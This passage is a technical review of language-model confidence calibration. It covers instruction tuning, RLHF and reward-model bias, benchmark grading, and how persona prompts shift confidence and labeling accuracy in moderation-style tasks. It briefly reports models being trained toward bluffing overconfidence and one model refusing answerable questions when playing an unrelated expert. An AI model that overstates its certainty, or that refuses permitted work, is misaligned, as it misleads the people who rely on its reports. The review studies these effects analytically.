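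It is also unclear how much the remedy helps to find errors, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECE, Brier scores and average confidence, but not AUROC. One of their plots is encouraging: a cluster of wrong answers got almost no confidence when presented as the user's, but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. The two prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer, so the experiment does not show that position alone caused the difference.

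The bias varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B. It was smaller on other tasks, with average differences in confidence of 7.5 to 19.6 points on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, showed the same bias on MMLU, at 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

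### Comparisons with mixed results

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* tested a task closer to moderation. The models sorted requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. Calibration could be measured for eight pairs of base and tuned models on 500 requests.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
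|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 | 23.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.157 | 0.179 | 15.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.380 | 0.448 | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 | 65.0% | 62.2% |

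Error rose in five cases and fell in three after tuning, and the average barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.211. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B had less than half the error of their base models.

The study of 30 models by Zhang and colleagues had the opposite result. Across its eight classification tasks, the ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.287 for tuned models and 0.191 for base models. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, however. The base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores of 5 and 6 out of 10, or 4 and 5, while the tuned models got written instructions, sometimes with a sample score of 2. Zhang's team found that very high scores in the examples raised the models' own scores, so the middling ones probably kept the base models' scores down.

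Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured token confidence and stated confidence on the same answers. They tested three pairs of models on grade-school science, MMLU and common-sense questions, which gives nine comparisons. Tuning raised the ECE of token confidence in all nine, from an average of 0.049 to 0.132. It lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six of the nine, and the average fell from 0.312 to 0.247.

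Tuning can improve calibration, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions. Accuracy was 82.2% both before and after tuning, but average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The model went from badly underconfident to mildly overconfident, and its ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085.

Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for its answer to each question. In all nine comparisons, the tuned model's explanations were more similar to one another than the base model's. On the common-sense questions, this held even when both models chose the same answer and the researchers matched the lengths of the explanations. They warn that repeated replies from a tuned model may therefore provide less independent evidence, which matters to anyone who uses agreement among samples as a confidence score.

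### Why the results differ

Differences between model families cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the same three pairs appear in both the intent study and the work by Proskurina and colleagues.

| Model | Change in token-confidence ECE on MMLU | Change in ECE on intent classification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.044 to 0.213 | 0.173 to 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 to 0.059 | 0.396 to 0.329 |
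| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.012 to 0.223 | 0.171 to 0.249 |

For Qwen and Llama, tuning made calibration worse on one test and better on the other. The model family still affects the size of the error after tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured five tuned models on four tasks with fixed answers, including sorting news by topic. ECE ranged from 0.016 to 0.086 for GLM-4 9B and from 0.154 to 0.357 for Gemma 3 4B. A tuned model can therefore be well calibrated without correction.

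A more likely explanation is how each study computed confidence. The MMLU scores are based only on the probabilities of the listed options. In the intent study, the models wrote free text, and the score was the probability of the full text, not renormalised over the 60 labels. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.45 to "alarm set", the correct label, and 0.25 to "set alarm", which means the same but is not on the list. If such answers are right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.45 is too low. Tuning teaches the model to copy the label exactly, which might raise the probability of "alarm set" to 0.70. The score would then be better calibrated, even though the model understood the request no better.

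The example also fits the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning usually raises confidence, so it improves calibration if the base model was underconfident and worsens it if the base model was already well calibrated. For the intent study this is a conjecture, because ECE does not show whether the base models were overconfident or underconfident.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. Proskurina and colleagues found that tuning raised Mistral's token-confidence ECE by 2 points on the science questions and by 21 on MMLU. The science questions were easier, and a model that is right 83% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 17 points on average. None of these studies measured intent classification with renormalised label probabilities, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the measure.

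Instruction tuning can appear to improve the calibration of stated confidence when only the chosen answer is scored, but worsen it when all options are scored. On MMLU, tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average stated confidence in its chosen answers from 59.8% to 68.7%, closer to its accuracy of about 72%, and the ECE fell. The same rise across all four options would have counted as worse overconfidence, because only 25% of the options are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options when they asked for confidence directly, which makes any rise in confidence look harmful.

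This cannot explain their first experiment. Their paper describes scoring all four options there too, but the figures fit a score for the chosen option alone. In its chat template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58.1% of questions correctly and had a reported ECE of 0.421. If it had put all its probability on one letter every time, its ECE would be 0.419 when scored on the chosen options and 0.209 when scored on all four.

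### From matching the data to earning a reward

Base training and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose 70% of comments of a certain kind are hateful, and the model gives "hateful" a probability of q. Its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. The loss therefore favours calibrated probabilities.

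Reinforcement learning instead has the model write answers and raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. If a correct label earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is largest at q = 1. The best strategy is to write "hateful" every time, so token confidence approaches 1 while accuracy stays at 70%.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities, which limits this effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best strategy adds the difference in average reward between the two labels, divided by β, to the logit margin. In the example, the difference is 0.4, so with β = 0.2 the margin rises by 2, from 0.85 to 2.85, and the confidence rises from 0.70 to about 0.95.

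Xie and colleagues tested this account by further training the tuned version of Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. They averaged the results over seven tasks.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
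| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced by far the best calibration, as the theory predicts. GRPO and DPO both lowered the ECE, although according to the paper's abstract they "degraded confidence reliability". Only DPO's AUROC was worse than the starting model's. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence when confidence is already close to 1. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results do not show how much damage that first round did.

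*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) provides direct evidence that the form of the reward affects confidence. In its experiments on models that reason before answering, ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward hurt calibration, while adding a Brier score to the reward improved it.

### Probability that collapses onto the preferred answer

Preference training may cause overconfidence even when it doesn't directly reward confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace this to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a model that matched their preferences would give A 70% of the two replies' combined probability. In practice, training tends to push A's share well above 70%.

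According to Xiao and colleagues, the pattern then spreads to pairs of replies not in the training data, and from there to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This raises the model's confidence in its right answers, which is mostly justified, but also in its wrong ones.

The main intervention was to train the models further on questions from the relevant subject, which reduced their ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. This shows the overconfidence is reversible. It is weaker evidence that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, because training on correct answers could also reduce overconfidence from other causes.

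### Reward models that prefer high scores

In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores to guide the language model's training. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to confident replies. They took two copies of each reply and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when people had rejected the reply.

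They then trained three versions of Llama-3-8B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The first used ordinary prompts. The second added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The third kept those requests but used a corrected reward model, trained to prefer high confidence scores on good replies and low confidence scores on bad ones. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the model answered without reasoning first.

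| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Object counting | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.861 | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.505 | 0.431 |
| PPO | 0.884 | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.508 | 0.408 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.895 | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.497 | 0.495 |
| The same, corrected reward model | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.385 |

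Replacing the reward model lowered the error on all six datasets. The last two versions used the same prompts, so this is good evidence that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence. The replacement had a similar effect in most comparisons on Mistral-7B.

The first two rows fit the theory less well. Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO made calibration worse, but here it lowered the ECE on four of the six datasets. The ECE rose on five of the six once the training prompts asked for confidence scores. A biased reward model may therefore harm calibration mainly when the training replies include confidence scores for it to reward. Even after the correction, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61, so the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

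### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers also choose training methods partly by how well the resulting models do on public benchmarks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* argues that these benchmarks encourage bluffing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the popular leaderboard evaluations the paper reviews, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

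A classifier that must always choose a label cannot answer "I don't know", so this argument applies to it only indirectly. It matters more that such grading ignores confidence. A correct label earns the same point at 0.55 confidence as at 0.99, so the grading does not discourage developers from releasing overconfident models. The review of leaderboards shows that the incentive exists but does not measure how much it changes the models. The experiment with a Brier score in the reward comes closest to testing that effect, although it changed the grading in one model's training, not the benchmarks developers use to compare models.

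### Which models the evidence covers

These comparisons between base and tuned models all used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and many used models with 8 billion or fewer. Companies rarely release the base versions of their leading commercial models, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on them. The own-answer experiment needs only a tuned model, but the only commercial model it tested, GPT-5.2, is no longer OpenAI's newest.

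Evidence on reasoning models is even thinner. The intent study included a version of Llama 8B trained on replies from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its ECE was 0.191, lower than for both the base and ordinary tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy was close to the base model's. But the study limited every reply to 20 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. The smallest DeepSeek model used up its 20 tokens before reaching an answer and got every request wrong.

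## What persona prompts do to confidence, accuracy and human agreement

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can add a persona to its prompt. The operators of a discussion site might tell the model to act as an experienced moderator to try to improve its labels, or as a member of a particular community to try to learn how that community would react. Either instruction can change the labels, the confidence scores, or both.

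An invented example separates the possible outcomes. Without a persona, a model labels 1,000 comments as hateful or not hateful, gets 800 right and has an average confidence of 0.85. The site then tries three personas:

| | Wrong labels that become right | Right labels that become wrong | Correct labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | – | – | 800 | 0.85 |
| Persona A | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0.75 |
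| Persona B | 50 | 50 | 800 | 0.85 |
| Persona C | 70 | 30 | 840 | 0.85 |

Persona A turns an overconfidence of 0.05 into an underconfidence of 0.05 and leaves every error in place. Persona B changes a tenth of the labels, correcting 50 errors but introducing 50 others. Only persona C improves accuracy. Measuring accuracy alone therefore does not distinguish A or B from using no persona, and measuring average confidence alone does not distinguish B from C.

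### Experts, laypeople and demographic groups

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found effects much like persona A's. They gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, ranging from high-school level to questions written by PhD-level experts. One prompt presented ten questions and asked for the answers. Another presented the same ten and asked how many the model could answer correctly. Using separate prompts was meant to reduce overconfidence. With no persona, GPT-4o's average estimate for college chemistry was 7.8 correct answers out of 10, but its average score was 5.7.

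An estimate like this describes the whole batch, so a moderator who learned that about eight of ten labels were right would still not know which ones to check.

For personas based on expertise, the researchers compared the model's confidence in the persona with its confidence in itself:

overplacement = (confidence in the persona − accuracy as the persona) − (confidence in itself − accuracy as itself)

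Suppose a model predicts that it will answer 8 questions correctly and gets 6. It predicts that an expert would get 9 and a layperson 4, but it still gets 6 when prompted to play either role. Its overplacement is (9 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 1 question for the expert and (4 − 6) − (8 − 6) = −4 questions for the layperson.

All three models had positive overplacement for experts and negative overplacement for laypeople, though their accuracy was about the same in every role. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o also underestimated a "randomly chosen person", while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates for that role were fairly balanced.

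The wording of the prompts limits what this result means. When asking for answers, Xu and colleagues told the models that they were experts or laypeople. When asking for the estimate, they described a person called A with that level of expertise and asked how many questions A could answer. A sensible estimate for A depends on how well real people do. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a hard set of such expert-level questions, people with PhDs in the subject get about 65% right and skilled non-experts with web access about 34%. Estimates of 6.5 and 3.4 out of 10 would therefore be good forecasts for people, but they would look like bias in this experiment because the models answer about equally well in both roles. The result shows that the models expect more of experts than of laypeople but don't act out the difference when they answer, which doesn't establish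 that playing a role changed their confidence in their own answers.

The demographic personas avoid this problem. Both prompts told the model that it belonged to a certain race, gender and age group, and the second asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident in every group. Their answers hardly changed, but both were less confident as women than as men or non-binary people, and less confident as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same for all groups.

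The findings on race are inconsistent. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues describe the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but in their results they report that this persona was among the most underconfident for both Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper therefore doesn't support any ranking of racial groups by confidence.

If individual labels show the same pattern, human review could be distorted. For example, a site might use personas to imitate a varied panel of annotators and send every label below a fixed confidence to a moderator. The moderator would then see more of the labels the model gave under a female persona, even if those labels were just as accurate.

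### Personality and overconfidence

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues told models to play a confident or a cautious character and found that the role made no significant difference to their confidence. Those models are now several generations old, and more detailed personality descriptions have since changed the stated confidence of newer models.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on judging search results. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). In a second prompt, they asked the model for its confidence in that grade, from 0 to 100. They used three collections containing about 15,500 passages that people had already graded.

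The researchers had a language model write ten personality prompts, one for the high end and one for the low end of each "Big Five" personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The default condition had no personality prompt. They tested three of the five models with two versions of the task instructions and the other two with one, which gives 24 comparisons between each personality and the default.

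The low-conscientiousness prompt reduced overconfidence in all 24 cases. It describes someone who likes to "go with the flow", leaves tasks until the last minute and speaks in a relaxed tone, but it does not mention doubt. The table gives each model's confidence, averaged across the collections and versions of the instructions.

| Model | Wrong labels, default | Wrong labels, low conscientiousness | Right labels, default | Right labels, low conscientiousness |
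|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Confidence in right labels also fell in 18 of the 24 comparisons. Five of the six exceptions were on Llama-3-8B, which was more confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones with or without the persona.

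With the persona, the gap between average confidence in right labels and in wrong labels widened in 21 of the 24 comparisons. On one collection, GPT-4o's confidence fell from 0.885 to 0.800 in wrong labels and from 0.974 to 0.953 in right ones. This suggests that the scores may have become better at ranking right labels above wrong ones, although Chen and colleagues did not report AUROC.

The persona also changed some labels, which complicates the comparison. If a persona corrects several high-confidence errors, average confidence in the remaining errors falls even if no individual score changes. A cleaner test would compare confidence only on items that received the same label with and without the persona.

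For most of these models, prompting for low conscientiousness made the scores less overconfident but the labels worse. It raised Cohen's kappa with the human graders in all six comparisons on DeepSeek-v3, from an average of 0.266 to 0.275, but lowered it in nearly all comparisons on the other models. Llama-3-70B's average kappa dropped from 0.199 to 0.144. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B's kappa fell from 0.064 to −0.003, which is no better than chance.

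The high-neuroticism prompt, which tells the model to express fears and doubts and make self-critical remarks, also reduced overconfidence on most models, but sometimes sharply lowered confidence in right labels too. In one comparison on GPT-4o-mini, average confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.56 for wrong labels and from 0.87 to 0.38 for right ones, leaving the model more confident when it was wrong. HMR, which combines confidence in right and wrong labels, still improved from 0.376 to 0.406. Agreement with the human graders barely changed, with a kappa of 0.269 instead of 0.262, so testing the labels alone would not have revealed the loss of confidence in right labels.

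These effects only partly match what psychologists have found in people. Neurotic people tend to report lower confidence, and so did most of the models given a neurotic persona. Extraverted people tend to be overconfident, but the extraverted persona lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its wrong labels on one collection from 0.81 to 0.70. The extraverted persona clearly increased overconfidence only in Llama-3-70B.

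Some of the change could come from adding any text to the prompt, since Zhang and colleagues had found that even irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence. The default condition in the personality study added no text, so the opposite personality, whose prompt has a similar form, is a better control. On one collection, Llama-3-70B's average confidence in wrong labels was 0.79 by default, 0.71 with low conscientiousness and 0.84 with high conscientiousness. Both personality prompts added a few sentences about organisation and planning but moved confidence in opposite directions, so the content of the persona must matter.

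### Personas that flip the label

Yuan and colleagues measured token probabilities instead of stated confidence, so we can see how a persona shifts the logit margin between "Yes, this is hate speech" and "No". Their largest dataset contained 20,620 tweets that people labelled either as hate speech or as offensive but not hateful.

The clearest contrast was on Qwen2.5-7B, between the Myers–Briggs types ESFP and ENFP. The two types differ in only one of four traits. ESFP people supposedly attend to concrete facts, and ENFP people to patterns and possibilities. With the ESFP persona, the margin was above zero for every tweet, so the model labelled the whole dataset hateful, including the tweets that people had called merely offensive. With the ENFP persona, the margins lay on both sides of zero and the model labelled 63% of the tweets "not hateful", so the two personas disagreed on that 63%.

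Other persona changes made little difference. On the same data, the INTJ and ISTJ personas, which also differ only in that trait, disagreed on just 8% of tweets. A small change to the description can therefore have a large effect or almost none, and it is hard to predict which from the name of the trait.

People with these personality types differ much less. The researchers asked 293 people at a university for their type and had them label 20 tweets, half of which the original annotators had labelled hateful. ESFP respondents called 67.5% of the tweets hateful and ENFP respondents more than 60%. The mix of tweets differed from the one the model was given, and each type had only about 18 respondents, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the survey showed no gap close to the one between 100% and 37%.

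In the survey, people of the "feeling" types tended to label more tweets hateful than the "thinking" types did, but in all four models the thinking personas produced higher raw scores for "Yes". Yuan and colleagues compared only the "Yes" scores, while the label depends on how far that score exceeds the score for "No". The result therefore does not prove that the thinking personas labelled more tweets hateful, but it gives no support to the idea that the models were imitating people of those types.

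The study's main results include no run without a persona, so we can't tell whether any of these personas improved the labels. On the largest dataset, most models disagreed with the human labels on more than 70% of tweets under most personas. Without that baseline, we don't know whether the personas caused those errors or only changed which tweets the models mislabeled.

### Does playing an expert help?

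AI companies often advise users to give the model an expert role, such as "a world-class Python developer". Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this advice on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 difficult questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and asked every question 25 times under each persona.

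On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the second set, expert personas helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose largest reported gain was 8.9 percentage points, from an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no significant gains on that set, which suggests that the improvement was specific to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

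Personas with little knowledge often reduced accuracy. On the science questions, o4-mini did significantly worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler. GPT-4o did significantly worse only as a toddler, which fits the earlier finding that its accuracy hardly changed as a layperson. It is fair to say that accuracy barely changed for the three models Xu and colleagues tested, but it is not safe to assume the same of other models.

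Basil and colleagues found that a persona could greatly raise or lower accuracy on a single question even when its overall effect was small, as with persona B in the example. A persona can also make the model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in an unrelated field, it declined an average of 10.6 times out of 25, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise.

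There is less evidence on expert personas for annotation, and it is no more encouraging. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled what tutors were doing in each message of a tutoring session, such as giving a hint or praising the student. They first worked separately, then agreed on a final label. The researchers built a persona for each expert from that expert's PhD thesis.

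Two copies of GPT-4o debated each of 336 messages on which the experts had at first disagreed, starting from the experts' original labels. The debates reached the experts' final label 47.6% of the time with the personas and 52.1% without them. The difference is about 15 messages and could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit from the personas.

He and colleagues also had four models label 825 messages with each persona and with none. Agreement was higher between different personas on the same model (a kappa of roughly 0.68 to 0.90) than between different models using the same persona (0.48 to 0.64). Changing the model would therefore give a team a more independent second opinion on its labels than changing the persona.

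Comparisons between personas can also depend on seemingly minor choices. In *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026), five small open models answered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 persona conditions, one of which had no persona. The researchers varied the persona wording, question format and temperature across 48 settings. The best and worst personas for a task changed from one setting to another.

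For Llama-3.1-8B, moving between two randomly chosen settings changed a persona's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on average. For Qwen2.5-14B, the change was only 1.6 points, but the questions a persona got right still varied. Of those it answered correctly in at least one setting, it missed an average of 53% in at least one other. Some of this is randomness, since the settings included high temperatures, but Guerra-Solano and Li found that changes to the question format had more effect than changes to the temperature. Testing one wording of each persona once can therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which persona is best.

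### Cases in which agreement improved

One persona, low agreeableness, did consistently improve agreement with people. Its prompt tells the model to be skeptical, critical and blunt. In the personality study by Chen and colleagues, this persona raised Cohen's kappa in all 24 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.048, with an average of about 0.025. On one collection, DeepSeek-v3's kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308.

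Those gains are modest, but they appeared across five models, three collections and two versions of the instructions, which makes them hard to attribute to chance. The researchers suggest that preference training makes models too ready to approve, so a critical persona makes them stricter about calling a passage relevant. They did not test this explanation, and they used only one wording of the persona.

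Better labels did not come with better-calibrated confidence. A low-agreeableness persona raised DeepSeek-v3's confidence in wrong labels in five of the six comparisons and left it unchanged in the sixth. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single personality is best for both labeling and calibration.

They therefore combined all the personalities. For each passage in a fourth collection, they fed the labels and confidence scores from the eleven conditions into a random forest classifier, which they trained on human grades for 10% of the passages and tested on the rest. With GPT-4o-mini and the plainer task instructions, the combination reached a kappa of 0.364, compared with 0.311 for the best single personality. Part of that gain may come from the training, because the single-personality results made no use of the human grades. A random forest trained on the default condition alone would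 have been a fairer comparison, but the paper does not report one.

The comparison with and without confidence scores is fairer because both versions had the same training labels. Removing the scores lowered kappa in all six tests, by 0.008 to 0.043. The largest drop, from 0.364 to 0.321, was with GPT-4o-mini and the plainer instructions. Stated confidence under different personas therefore added some information about the right label beyond the labels themselves.

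Demographic personas have also improved hate speech labels, but not on every model. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models sort 500 social media posts into "normal", "offensive" and "hate speech". They compared a prompt with no persona to 21 personas, each with a single attribute such as a religion, a political view or an age. They counted calling a normal post offensive as a one-step error and calling it hate speech as a two-step error.

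For Mistral-Medium, 11 of the 21 personas were significantly better than no persona. The best, an atheist, reduced the average error from 0.717 steps to 0.551. For Qwen3-32B, 16 of the 21 were significantly worse than no persona. GPT-OSS-120B changed the least. The same persona prompt can therefore help one model and harm another, and the study gives no way to predict which.

Most of the improvement seems to come from fewer false alarms. Without a persona, all three models overestimated how bad the posts were, and the most successful personas reduced this bias. Mistral-Medium's error dropped most for posts that attacked no particular group, most of which were normal. The best persona for those posts reduced the error from 0.967 to 0.709, while the best persona for posts about race reduced it only from 0.596 to 0.487. If the persona mainly makes the model less likely to call a post hateful,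 a site might get the same effect by raising its threshold for that label.

The personas did not seem to help by supplying a group's point of view. On posts about religion, Mistral-Medium did best with the persona of a white person, and much the same personas did best whichever group the posts were about. The models also had to pick out the words that justified each label, and no persona significantly improved that choice.

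Yang and colleagues then tested the idea on film-review sentiment and common-sense questions, which people from six demographic groups had labelled. They gave the models a persona from each group and compared the answers with that group's labels. Matching the persona to the group mostly changed nothing and brought no significant benefit on either task. It sometimes hurt Qwen3-32B, whose sentiment score dropped by 9.2 percentage points when it played a young black woman. The study did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether the personas affected it.

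The case for personas is stronger when the aim is to predict how a particular person will rate a text. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, gave six models the characteristics of individual annotators and asked them to predict those annotators' labels on four tasks. Depending on the dataset, the characteristics included age and gender, political attitudes, or habits such as media use.

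The personas raised GPT-4's kappa with individual annotators from 0.12 to 0.20 on an irony task, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.40 on rating the toxicity of tweets. Averaged over the six models, kappa improved significantly only for irony. On the three tasks with rating scales, however, the average distance between the models' ratings and the annotators' shrank significantly, though exact matches did not become much more common. All six models date from 2023, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current ones.

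Personas helped most on texts where people disagreed often but only slightly. Suppose four people rate one comment 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and another comment 1, 1, 5 and 5. A persona can move a prediction from 3 to 4 on the first comment, but the models rarely made the large shift needed for the second. Yes-or-no questions don't allow this distinction, because people who disagree always give opposite answers.

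The benefit is also limited, because demographic characteristics explain little of how people label text. A model that used them perfectly would still get many individual labels wrong. In ten datasets on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony, Hu and Collier found that information about the annotators explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their labels. By contrast, similar information explained about 72% of the variation in how people said they had voted in the 2012 US presidential election.

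A site can estimate this ceiling before paying for a large run with personas. It needs several annotators' labels for the same comments and some information about each annotator. It can then use a simple regression to measure how much of the disagreement the annotators' characteristics explain. For ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, they explained 3%. When the share is that small, a persona based on those characteristics can reproduce very little of the disagreement.

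## Why a prompt can lower confidence without adding correct answers

Several personas in these experiments changed a model's confidence much more than its accuracy. This can easily happen because a prompt can shrink or shift every confidence score at once while leaving most or all of the labels unchanged.

### Shrinking and shifting the margins

The sign of the logit margin m, here the score for "hateful" minus the score for "not hateful", decides the label, and its size decides the token confidence:

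confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|m|)).

Suppose a new prompt halves every margin. Confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.82 for a comment with a margin of 3, and from 0.73 to 0.62 for one with a margin of −1. The labels stay the same, and so does the AUROC, because the comments keep their order of confidence.

A prompt could instead add a constant to every margin. Suppose a persona makes the model slower to call anything hateful by lowering each margin by 1:

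| Margin before | Label and confidence before | Margin after | Label and confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | hateful, 0.95 | 2.0 | hateful, 0.88 |
| 0.5 | hateful, 0.62 | −0.5 | not hateful, 0.62 |
| −1.2 | not hateful, 0.77 | −2.2 | not hateful, 0.90 |

Only comments with margins between 0 and 1 change labels. If there are 60 of these and 35 are really not hateful, the persona corrects 35 errors and introduces 25, for a net gain of 10. If only 20 are not hateful, it corrects 20 errors and introduces 40, for a net loss of 20.

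We should expect the second kind of result from a well-calibrated model. At a margin of 0.5, a calibrated "hateful" label is right 62% of the time, so flipping such labels creates more errors than it fixes. A constant shift therefore raises accuracy only if the model was using one of the labels too often. In that case the site doesn't need the persona, because it could get exactly the same labels by keeping the old prompt and calling a comment hateful only when the margin is above 1.

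The shift lowers confidence in the remaining "hateful" labels and raises it in the "not hateful" ones. Average confidence falls if the model labels most of the test set hateful, and may rise otherwise. The AUROC can also change, because the shift can change how the labels rank by confidence. In the table, the third comment starts with lower confidence than the first and ends with higher confidence, even though the persona added the same number to every margin and so contributed no information about any particular comment.

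### The ten labels with lower scores

A stated confidence doesn't have to follow the margin, so a prompt can change it without changing the label. In the earlier ten-label example, a model gave five labels a score of 0.9 and got four right, then gave the other five a score of 0.6 and got two right. If a prompt for a cautious persona lowered every score by the same amount and left the labels unchanged, six of the ten labels would still be right.

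| Amount subtracted | Scores | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.462 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.549 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.516 |

Subtracting 0.15 brings average confidence down to the accuracy of 0.60 and cuts the ECE by two-thirds. Subtracting 0.40 makes the model underconfident, and both the ECE and the Brier score are worse than at the start.

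HMR improves in both cases. Subtracting 0.40 raises RO, the measure for wrong labels, from 0.325 to 0.725. It also lowers RU, the measure for right labels, from 0.80 to 0.40, so the two values are closer together. A researcher who reported only HMR would describe the third row as an improvement on the first.

Calibration can therefore improve after a change of prompt even if the model has used no new information. Anyone with the ten reference labels could have got the same result by subtracting 0.15 from the original scores.

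### How a prompt could lower confidence in a real model

Researchers have directly tested whether models compute their stated confidence partly separately from their answers. They have only partly tested the effect of adding text. The other explanations below are conjectures that fit some of the evidence.

The simplest conjecture is that the model writes the confidence that the character in the prompt would express. An anxious person hedges more than a confident one, even if both give the same answer. This fits the persona experiments, in which models predicted better results when playing experts than when playing laypeople but answered about equally well in both roles. But those experiments measured only what the models wrote, so they can't distinguish this explanation from others.

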